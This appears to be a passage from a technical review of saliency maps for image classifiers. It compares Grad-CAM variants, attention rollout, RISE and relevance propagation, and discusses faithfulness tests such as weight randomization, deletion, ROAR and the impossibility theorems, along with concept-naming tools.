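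RISE's maps can be noisy, particularly when objects differ in size, because even 8,000 masks are a small sample of the possible ones. More fundamentally, every method that hides pixels produces images unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may therefore fall simply because the picture is strange. A mask may also raise the score by creating a misleading shape. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a classifier can mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon.

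### Other ways to weight feature maps

Several methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but compute the weights differently. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a mask. The higher the class score for the masked image, the larger the map's weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) motivate this with an example in *Score-CAM*. In their example, the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight covered an animal's head but raised the class score least when used as a mask.

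The Score-CAM paper reports a test on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, keeping only the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The difference is large, but the test favors Score-CAM because it resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights. The published algorithm passes the weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so a feature map that counts against the class still adds to the heatmap. Grad-CAM would subtract it. Score-CAM needs 2,048 masked forward passes for the last layer of ResNet-50.

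Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how much the class score drops. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives each map's weight as the drop divided by the original score, so a map whose removal lowers the score from 10 to 8 gets a weight of 0.2. Only the layers after the chosen one have to run again, so each pass takes less computation than Score-CAM's. Ablation-CAM's inventors argue that it is immune to saturation. That is true of a single feature map, but two maps that carry the same evidence can both get a weight of zero, as with $a$ and $b$ above. Ablation-CAM also performed unusually in a comparison on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *DecomCAM* (2024) suggests that setting feature maps to zero may not suit large pretrained models.

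Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. It needs one backward pass and can produce usable maps at earlier layers, where the grid is finer. According to Eshghi and colleagues, users often combine its shallow and deep maps to get both detail and a clear link to the class, and the result depends on how they combine them. Because LayerCAM drops negative gradients, its map doesn't add up to the logit in the networks where HiResCAM's does.

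### Explaining one class against another

Grad-CAM highlights whatever raises the logit of a class, including features that raise the logits of similar classes just as much. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are almost identical, and both highlight the body.

Finer-CAM, from Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, replaces the logit with a difference between two logits, $S_c-\gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class. By linearity, the weight of feature map $k$ becomes

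$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

Suppose a "blue body" map has a weight of 0.5 for both birds, and a "wing colour" map has 0.3 for the grosbeak and −0.1 for the grandala. With $\gamma=0.6$, the body's weight falls to 0.2 and the wing's rises to 0.36, so the wing now counts for more. This comparison uses only the classifier's weights, so it doesn't require a photograph of a grandala. Subtracting one finished heatmap from another gives a different result because the ReLU has already removed the negative cells, and in practice the resulting maps are noisy.

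Zhang and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.6$ and averaged over the three most similar classes. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, applying this to Grad-CAM raised the share of the heatmap inside the box around the bird from 58.2% to 62.9%. For LayerCAM, the share rose from 62.5% to 68.2%. On photographs of cars, Grad-CAM improved by only 0.4 points. The box surrounds the whole bird, so this test cannot show whether the heatmap highlights the distinguishing trait.

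Deletion scores hardly changed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the score ignoring similar classes. They proposed instead hiding the top 5% of pixels and measuring how much more the probability of the right class falls than that of its closest rival. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this difference rose from 0.174 to 0.192. It rose to 0.198 when they compared the target only with the network's second guess, and stayed at 0.174 when they used the fourth. Finer-CAM is designed to find the pixels that score well on this measure, so the improvement is not surprising, but the results show that the method depends on a well-chosen rival.

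### Heatmaps for transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, but people still use Grad-CAM on them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to these models, and most of the papers did not fully explain how. The user has to choose values inside the network to stand in for the feature maps, such as the patch vectors before self-attention, the attention weights or the output of each attention head. The heatmap's meaning depends on this choice. The user then has to discard the class token and arrange the patches in a grid again.

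The patch vectors that leave the last layer do not work if the classifier reads only the class token, because they cannot affect the output and their gradients are zero. A popular software library avoids this by using the patch vectors just before self-attention. But earlier layers have already mixed the patches, so the evidence may have come from somewhere else in the image.

Attention rollout uses the attention weights and needs only a forward pass. It averages the attention matrices of all heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix, and multiplies the layers together:

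$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Id},\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the skip connection, through which each vector passes to the next layer unchanged. The class token's row of $R$ estimates how much of each patch reached the class token. This row is the same for every class, so rollout cannot show separate evidence for "dog" and "cat". Rollout also leaves out the other calculations in each layer, and a patch can receive a lot of attention without affecting the decision.

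Relevance propagation can separate the classes. It starts with the score of one class and distributes it backwards through the layers, using rules designed to keep the total constant. Eshghi and colleagues describe a version by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that handles attention and skip connections and outperformed maps based on attention alone. This version needs a set of rules for each component of the network, which someone has to rewrite for a new architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues object to the older form of relevance propagation because it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

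### Why there is no single ranking

Eshghi and colleagues concluded in their review of class activation maps that the field "cannot be ranked along one dimension". Gradient methods are fast but coarse, and gradient-free ones may be more faithful but usually take more computation. Sharper maps are not always more closely tied to what the model uses. On CUB, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that Score-CAM put the most heat inside the bird's bounding box (67.0%, against 62.5% for LayerCAM and 58.2% for Grad-CAM) but had the worst deletion score of the three.

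Runtime differences are easier to establish. Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass, while Score-CAM needed thousands of forward passes on CLIP. The variant gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most promising feature maps and scores only those, which took roughly an eighth of the time. ReciproCAM hides positions in the feature maps instead of whole maps, and its developers reported it to be 148 times faster than Score-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM and similar methods for a first look.

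### A test on wafer maps

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) proposed a rule for matching methods to models. Under their "native-readout hypothesis", a saliency map is more faithful the closer its method is to the operations the model uses to reach its decision. They consider attention rollout close to those operations because it reads the attention weights that carry information to a transformer's class token, and Grad-CAM more distant because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

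Jia and colleagues tested the idea on wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc are defective. The 172,950 labelled maps fall into nine classes, such as rings, scratches and no pattern. The team trained four networks three times each and explained 594 test images per network. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its features on a grid that shrinks in stages, much like a convolutional network. They also applied RISE to all four networks as a common control.

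The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. "Own method" means rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other networks. The first column averages three training runs, and the other columns come from one run per network.

| Network | Wafers, own method | Wafers, RISE | Wafers, own method, blurring pixels | Photographs, own method | Photographs, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
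| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

In the main test, which set deleted pixels to zero, rollout did far better than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks was about as good as deleting pixels in random order. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, but the ranking held on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny instead of rollout, the score rose to 0.492, so the advantage came from rollout, not the network. RISE gave similar scores for all four networks, which supports the same conclusion.

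However, RISE also beat rollout without using the network's internals, so a method evidently does not need to follow the model's own operations closely to score well. Part of the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM may come from resolution, since ViT-Tiny divides a wafer map into 16 by 16 patches while Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells.

When Jia and colleagues removed pixels by blurring them instead of setting them to zero, the ranking changed: ResNet-18 came first and ViT-Tiny fell to third. The ranking is therefore fragile, although zero is the natural choice for wafer maps, where it means background, and blurring may leave enough of a defect for the network to recognize.

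The hypothesis also failed to carry over to MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial objects and materials, some with defects. Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst faithfulness score of the four pairings, and RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on the other three networks. Yet rollout overlapped best with the defects that people had marked, so better localization again did not mean better faithfulness. This second test is weaker evidence because it used pretrained networks and only one training run each. The hypothesis held on wafer maps when deleted pixels were set to zero, but it is not a general rule for choosing a method.

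The table below matches common situations to methods that suit them.

| Model type | Question | Suitable method | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, or a transformer with a spatial grid such as Swin | Which regions raise this class's logit? | Grad-CAM at the last spatial layer | Coarse grid |
| Convolutional network | Where is the evidence in finer detail? | LayerCAM at an earlier layer | Noisier and less specific to the class |
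| Convolutional network with similar classes | Why this class and not a similar one? | Finer-CAM | Depends on the rival class |
| Any differentiable network | How much did each pixel add, compared with a baseline? | Integrated Gradients | Depends on the baseline |
| Any model, even without access to its internals | Which regions keep the class score high when others are hidden? | RISE | Thousands of passes on unnatural images |
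| Vision transformer with a class token | Which patches reach the class token? | Attention rollout | Same map for every class |
| Vision transformer | Which patches support this class? | Relevance propagation | Needs rules for each architecture |

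## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

Every saliency method produces a heatmap for any network, even an untrained one, so a convincing heatmap is not evidence that the method works. There is also no correct map to compare it with. But a user can change the model or the image in a way that should either alter a faithful map or leave it unchanged, then check whether the heatmap responds as expected.

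### Randomizing the model

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses its trained weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output layer and working toward the input until no trained weights remained. After each step, they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals.

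They also tested whether the maps depend on the labels. They shuffled the labels of a training set, so a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7, and trained small networks on it to over 95% training accuracy. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorizing the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

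Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, so a person checking by eye would probably have accepted them. But the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation stayed higher when they ignored the signs of the values.

This happens because random weights scramble the gradient, including its sign, but the gradient is then multiplied by the difference between the image and the baseline, which is simply the photograph. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the test with and without the multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). Without it, the maps soon looked random, and their structural similarity to the original (SSIM, which compares local patterns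 of brightness and contrast) was almost half as high. They recommend looking at both versions of a map, which takes no extra computation.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so any two of its maps share large smooth areas. SSIM can mislead in this test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) found high SSIM between maps from a trained and a fully randomized detector because both contained a checkerboard pattern.

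### How much the randomization test proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can determine the test's result. A typical test photograph contains one centred object. A trained network should rely on that object, but an untrained network may also respond to it because there is little else in the picture. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the saliency method is working properly.

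They therefore designed tasks for which trained and untrained networks should use different parts of the image. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the espresso's group of classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of an untrained network highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients gave the same result, so both methods pass on these tasks.

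Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye and tested only two methods, but their examples show that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. The original finding still matters for ordinary photographs. If the method produces the same map of a bird for a trained network and an untrained one, the map gives no information about what the network learned in training.

The network's architecture also affects the test's result. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the test on three object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognize, and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN, an older detector, and well on EfficientDet-D0. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, which explains the second result, since Guided Backpropagation differs from a plain gradient only at ReLUs. They scored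 the maps by eye on only 15 images, so the exact ranking of detectors means little, but a method that passes on one network evidently can't be assumed to pass on another.

The test can show that a method is unsuitable for a task, but a method whose maps depend on the weights can pass and still highlight the wrong pixels. Grad-CAM passes, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found over a fifth of its heat in a strip of the image that their network could not use.

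### Removing the highlighted pixels

If the highlighted pixels matter to the model's output, removing them should change that output. The deletion score from the RISE experiments measures this effect. Researchers remove pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, so a low score means that the probability fell early.

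Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the whole image, 0.4 with half the pixels removed and 0.1 with all of them removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$\frac{0.9+0.4}{2}\times 0.5+\frac{0.4+0.1}{2}\times 0.5=0.325+0.125=0.45$$

A second map of the same image ranks the pixels differently, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The area under its curve is 0.425 + 0.225 = 0.65, which is worse than the first map's because the half of the image that the second map ranked highest contained little that the network needed.

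The insertion test instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. IROF (iterative removal of features) is a variant of deletion that divides the image into segments and removes them in order of average saliency. It reports the area above the curve, so a higher score is again better.

A deletion score means little on its own because it depends on the network's starting confidence. If another image gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.325, which is lower than 0.45 mostly because the curve started lower. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only cases with similar starting confidence. It is also essential to compare the score with one for pixels removed in random order, since any network's confidence eventually falls as pixels are removed.

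### The trouble with blanked-out images

Deletion has the same weakness as occlusion and RISE: the probability may fall only because the altered picture is unlike the training images.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The study removed patches in four ways, including painting them black and masking them from the transformer's attention. Masking takes a patch out of the computation, so the network never processes an artificial square. The table gives deletion scores for two of the four ways, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout uses gradients to make an attention rollout map specific to a class.

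| Order of removal | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beat a random order and HiResCAM did slightly worse. The black value lay far outside the range of the real scans, so removing any patches was enough to disrupt the network. With masking, all three methods were clearly better than random. The study concludes that rankings depend strongly on how the evaluator removes patches. The evidence doesn't fully support this for the two best methods, which swapped places by margins well within the statistical error. The choice of replacement had a much clearer effect on whether the test could distinguish good maps from random ones.

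The same study's comparison favoured Grad-CAM, whose maps are specific to a class, over plain attention rollout, whose maps are not. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes to make the comparison fairer, its score with masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind plain rollout at 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from its maps being class-specific.

### Removing pixels and retraining

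Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the most salient pixels, for example the top 10%, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the network being tested. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels carried information about the class. The test repeats this for larger shares of pixels, up to 90%.

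Their control experiment shows how misleading it can be to delete pixels without retraining the network. A ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on intact ImageNet images. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it in that form.

When Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR, removing the pixels picked out by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation hurt accuracy no more than removing random ones. SmoothGrad was no better, but two variants did far better than random: one squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. They did not test Grad-CAM, but it did well in a smaller ROAR experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive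 Information* (2021), which used the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. In that experiment, accuracy did not drop for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed.

Grad-CAM's good result may have more to do with the smoothness of its maps than with their faithfulness. The 2021 paper raises this possibility and reports that its own method's maps scored about as well as Grad-CAM's once they were blurred, although blurring adds no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test designed to avoid unnatural replacements. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for a solid missing block.

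More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that it measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. For the invented tumour classifier, a faithful map highlights the metal tag. ROAR would remove the tag from every scan and retrain. The new network might then learn to recognize the tumours and stay accurate, which would give the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue is gone. They argue that when it does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. That is reasonable, but it means a good ROAR score is stronger evidence than a bad one.

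The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. That much training can be worthwhile for someone developing a saliency method, but rarely for someone who wants to explain one classifier.

### Why the scores disagree

Better ways of replacing pixels would not make all the scores agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight measures in a common mathematical form and found that they test different claims about a model. Deletion tests whether the output depends on the highlighted pixels. Insertion tests whether those pixels alone are enough to support the output. A third group of measures tests whether the numbers in the map predict how much the output changes.

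Dependence and support can differ even without measurement error. In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of "bicycle". One saliency map highlights the handlebars, and another highlights the front wheel.

| Part | Probability with only this part | Probability without this part |
|---|---|---|
| Handlebars | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Front wheel | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The handlebars are fairly distinctive, while a single wheel could belong to many things. But two wheels together are strong evidence, so removing one lowers the model's score more than removing the handlebars does. The handlebar map is therefore better on the insertion test, and the wheel map is better on the deletion test. Which map is more faithful depends on what the user takes a map to show.

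Such conflicts are common. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on three networks, using ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.525), but its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 of a variant of Integrated Gradients. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps restore the object quickly but also include a lot of the image that is irrelevant. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a study of models that outline objects, also found that insertion tended to favour broad maps and ranked the methods differently from deletion. It uses insertion only as a supplementary check.

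The benchmark also showed that no method was best on every network. On average over all datasets and six measures, SmoothGrad ranked first for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM for the vision transformer and occlusion for CLIP. The CLIP image encoder in the benchmark has the same basic architecture as the vision transformer, so different methods probably ranked first for those two networks because of how the networks were trained.

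Some people prefer a single number. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, but notes that both are sensitive to the test's settings. The combined score makes methods easy to rank, but it hides conflicts like the one in the bicycle example.

Even a map that does well on both tests may fail to answer the user's question. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), neither score measures whether a map distinguishes a class from a similar one. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) argues that a partly erased image may produce the same output by a different route through the network. The tests measure only the output, so they cannot detect this. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude that existing evaluations do not compare saliency maps fairly or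 meaningfully.

Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic, arguing that disagreement between measures is to be expected and that the intended use should decide which one to trust. Deletion is the relevant test for checking whether a classifier relies on a hospital tag, while insertion is more useful to someone who wants to crop images without losing the diagnosis.

### Small changes to the image

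Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that two images that look identical and get the same prediction often get quite different explanations, though the explanations should presumably be similar. They searched for a change to the image that altered the map as much as possible while keeping the change to each pixel small and the predicted class the same. In one case, a network still recognized a trailer truck, but the saliency had moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

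"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference image, on 512 ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb. Even without a deliberate attack, when every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000. Those 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image, however, and the random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The instability therefore matters less to someone who reads a map for its general region than to someone who relies on individual pixels.

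The cause is the curvature of the network's function. If $\delta$ is a small change to the image $x$, the gradient of the class score $S$ changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear model $H$ is zero, and the map never changes. A deep network bends sharply in many directions, and in some of them the gradient swings round while the score barely moves.

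Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map is supposed to show the network's sensitivity at one particular image, so the map may be right both before and after the image is changed. In that case, the network is fragile rather than the saliency method.

Other types of method are unstable too. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), adding ordinary random noise to handwritten digits hardly affected the predicted probability but considerably changed the maps from both occlusion and LIME. LIME hides segments of an image at random and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.

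However, stability does not show that a method is faithful. A method that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable. Kowsar and colleagues found that methods with similar faithfulness scores could differ greatly in stability. They measured an instability of exactly zero for occlusion on ResNet-50, which they attributed to its fixed sliding window. The window cannot be the whole explanation, because occlusion with the same window had an instability of 0.467 on the vision transformer, similar to the values they found for unstable methods.

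### What the impossibility theorems prove

The tests described so far are experiments. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) instead proves mathematically that some methods cannot reliably show how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, although people often use them for this purpose.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete (the values add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's value depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

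Three models with a single input show where the difficulty comes from. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | If the input rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x,1)$ | 0 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| $\max(x-1,0)$ | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(x,3-x)$ | 0 | 1 | Output falls |

A complete method must give the input a value of 1 in all three cases, because the output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. The value therefore cannot be used to tell whether a slight increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

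Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens in general. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value for a feature, some model has both, because one can adjust the function between the image's neighbourhood and the baseline until the attribution reaches the chosen value. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood and that the models can represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

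Therefore, no rule for interpreting the values can be reliable for all such models. Suppose a rule is used to detect whether a feature matters locally. Its lowest detection rate across these models can be no higher than its highest false positive rate, and flipping a coin would do as well.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks are not built to fool a saliency method, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. On three sets of small images, they tested how well saliency methods could predict whether changing a single pixel would raise the class score, and whether the score was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorems do not cover. The last three sometimes did much better on tabular data with only a few features. The image experiments sampled only ten pixels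 per image and changed them one at a time, while most people who look at a heatmap want to know about a region. The theorems extend to groups of features, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether real maps fail for whole regions.

Despite the theorems, Integrated Gradients still correctly divides up the difference in the model's output between an image and its baseline, as it was designed to do, and a plain gradient is still reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorems do not cover Grad-CAM, because its values do not generally add up to the required difference, and the experiments did not include it. This is no reason to trust Grad-CAM more, since plain gradients, which the theorems also do not cover, still failed on images.

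Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, change it several times and look at the output. They calculated how many tries this takes for a model whose output can change at most $L$ times as fast as its input. If the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ from changes of up to $\delta$, then $n$ random tries will find it with a probability of at least

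$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L=1$, an effect of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, five tries give a probability of 92%. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may vary independently, and ten pixels need roughly 20,000. But a user who suspects that the model relies on a specific feature, such as a hospital tag, can paint over it and run one forward pass per image instead of searching every combination.

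### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with quick tests that can rule a method out, and to run slower ones only when there is a reason to.

1. **Decide what the map should show.** "The output depends on this region" and "this region is enough for the output" need different tests. If the question is about one known object, such as a tag, it may be quicker to skip the map and edit the image.
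2. **Randomize the weights from the top layer down.** A few dozen images are enough to expose a method that draws the same picture regardless. Some should contain more than one object. Compare the maps by rank correlation, keeping the signs if there are any, as well as by eye.
3. **Run deletion or insertion, whichever fits the claim.** Removing 5% of the pixels at a time takes about 20 forward passes per image. Include a random order, and replace the pixels in at least two ways. If the map beats the random order with only one of them, the result is inconclusive.
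4. **Add slight noise to the image and recompute the map.** If the prediction holds but the highlighted region moves, the map should not support a claim about that region.
5. **Edit the highlighted region in a realistic way.** Replace a tag with ordinary background, for example, and check the output on many images. Any conclusion that someone will act on deserves this test, even if the map passed all the others.

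ROAR is worth running only for someone who is choosing a saliency method for a whole dataset and can train dozens of networks.

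## Using saliency maps to find out what a model has learned

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut that a classifier had learned. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 photographs for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other photographs from the same search but was only 82% accurate on a test set that balanced men and women across the two professions. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

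The team put more images of female doctors and male nurses into the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%.

The maps led to the hypothesis, but most of the evidence for it came from other checks. A highlighted face could mean that the network used hair length, glasses or the edge of a surgical cap. The pattern of mistakes and the gender counts made a gender stereotype the most likely explanation, and retraining showed that the imbalance had been hurting accuracy. Sorting the mistakes by gender would have revealed the same problem without a heatmap, but someone would first have had to suspect that gender mattered.

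### Where the evidence is, and what it is

A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction is, but doesn't identify which feature there matters. For example, a bird classifier's map would highlight a wing in much the same way whether the network was responding to the wing's colour, the texture of its feathers, its outline, or a photographer's watermark that happens to cross it.

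In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Grad-CAM on computer-drawn scenes of red and blue cubes and balls. They attached two final layers to one backbone, one to recognize shape and the other to recognize colour. The two layers' Grad-CAM maps for the same picture were nearly identical, because both highlighted the object.

Several tools are meant to name the feature as well as locate it. In the later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used a method that labels a network's channels by comparing their activations with outlines people have drawn around objects and materials in images. They listed the labels of the channels with the highest and lowest Grad-CAM weights. For a bookstore, the highest included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky" and "road". The method relies on each channel detecting one thing and on someone having outlined that thing. One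 explanation for "elevator door" left out "door" because no door channel matched the outlines well enough to get a label.

TextCAM replaces the outlines with CLIP, the model that matches images with text. For each channel, it finds the training images that activate the channel most and least. CLIP turns these images into vectors, and a standard statistical method finds the direction $p_j$ that best separates the two groups. TextCAM then combines the directions for one image and class:

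$$T_c=\sum_j w_j^c\,a_j\,p_j$$

Here $w_j^c$ is the channel's Grad-CAM weight and $a_j$ is its average activation in the image. Finally, TextCAM picks a few words whose CLIP vectors add up to roughly $T_c$, with a penalty for choosing near-synonyms.

TextCAM's result depends on CLIP and on the word list, which Zhao and colleagues generated with ChatGPT for ordinary photographs. If CLIP does not detect a difference in scanner grain, TextCAM cannot name it. It also cannot easily separate things that occur together. If all the images that most strongly activate a channel show huskies on snow, the channel's direction may represent the dog, the snow or both.

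TextCAM's top word was correct for all 100 test images of cubes and balls with each final layer. This shows that it can distinguish colour from shape, but because it had only six words to choose from, the result doesn't show that it would find the right word among thousands.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can switch to a different feature in the same part of an image. They trained a shape classifier on images in which colour matched shape 90% of the time, then zeroed the 175 of its 2,048 channels that best predicted colour. Accuracy on colour-balanced images rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. TextCAM's words changed from colours to shapes, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed about the same. Because a separate colour classifier had picked the channels, the experiment is stronger evidence that heatmaps can miss such a change than that TextCAM can discover a shortcut.

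Concept activation vectors start from a concept that the user already has in mind. To test whether a network uses the spiky edges of a lung nodule, for example, the user collects images with spiky edges and a control set with smooth ones. A linear classifier trained on the network's activations for the two sets gives a direction $v$ that stands for "spiky". The method then checks, for each image $x$ of a class, whether moving the activations $a$ a little in that direction would raise the logit:

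$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of images with } \nabla_a S_c(x)\cdot v>0}{\text{number of images}}$$

A score of 0.9 for "malignant" means that more spikiness would raise the logit in 90% of the images. It does not show how much the logit would rise, because it only counts the images in which it would. The method assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations and that the two sets of images differ only in that concept. If most of the spiky nodules came from one hospital, the direction may partly represent the hospital.

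A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations $a$ of one layer as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d z+b_d,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

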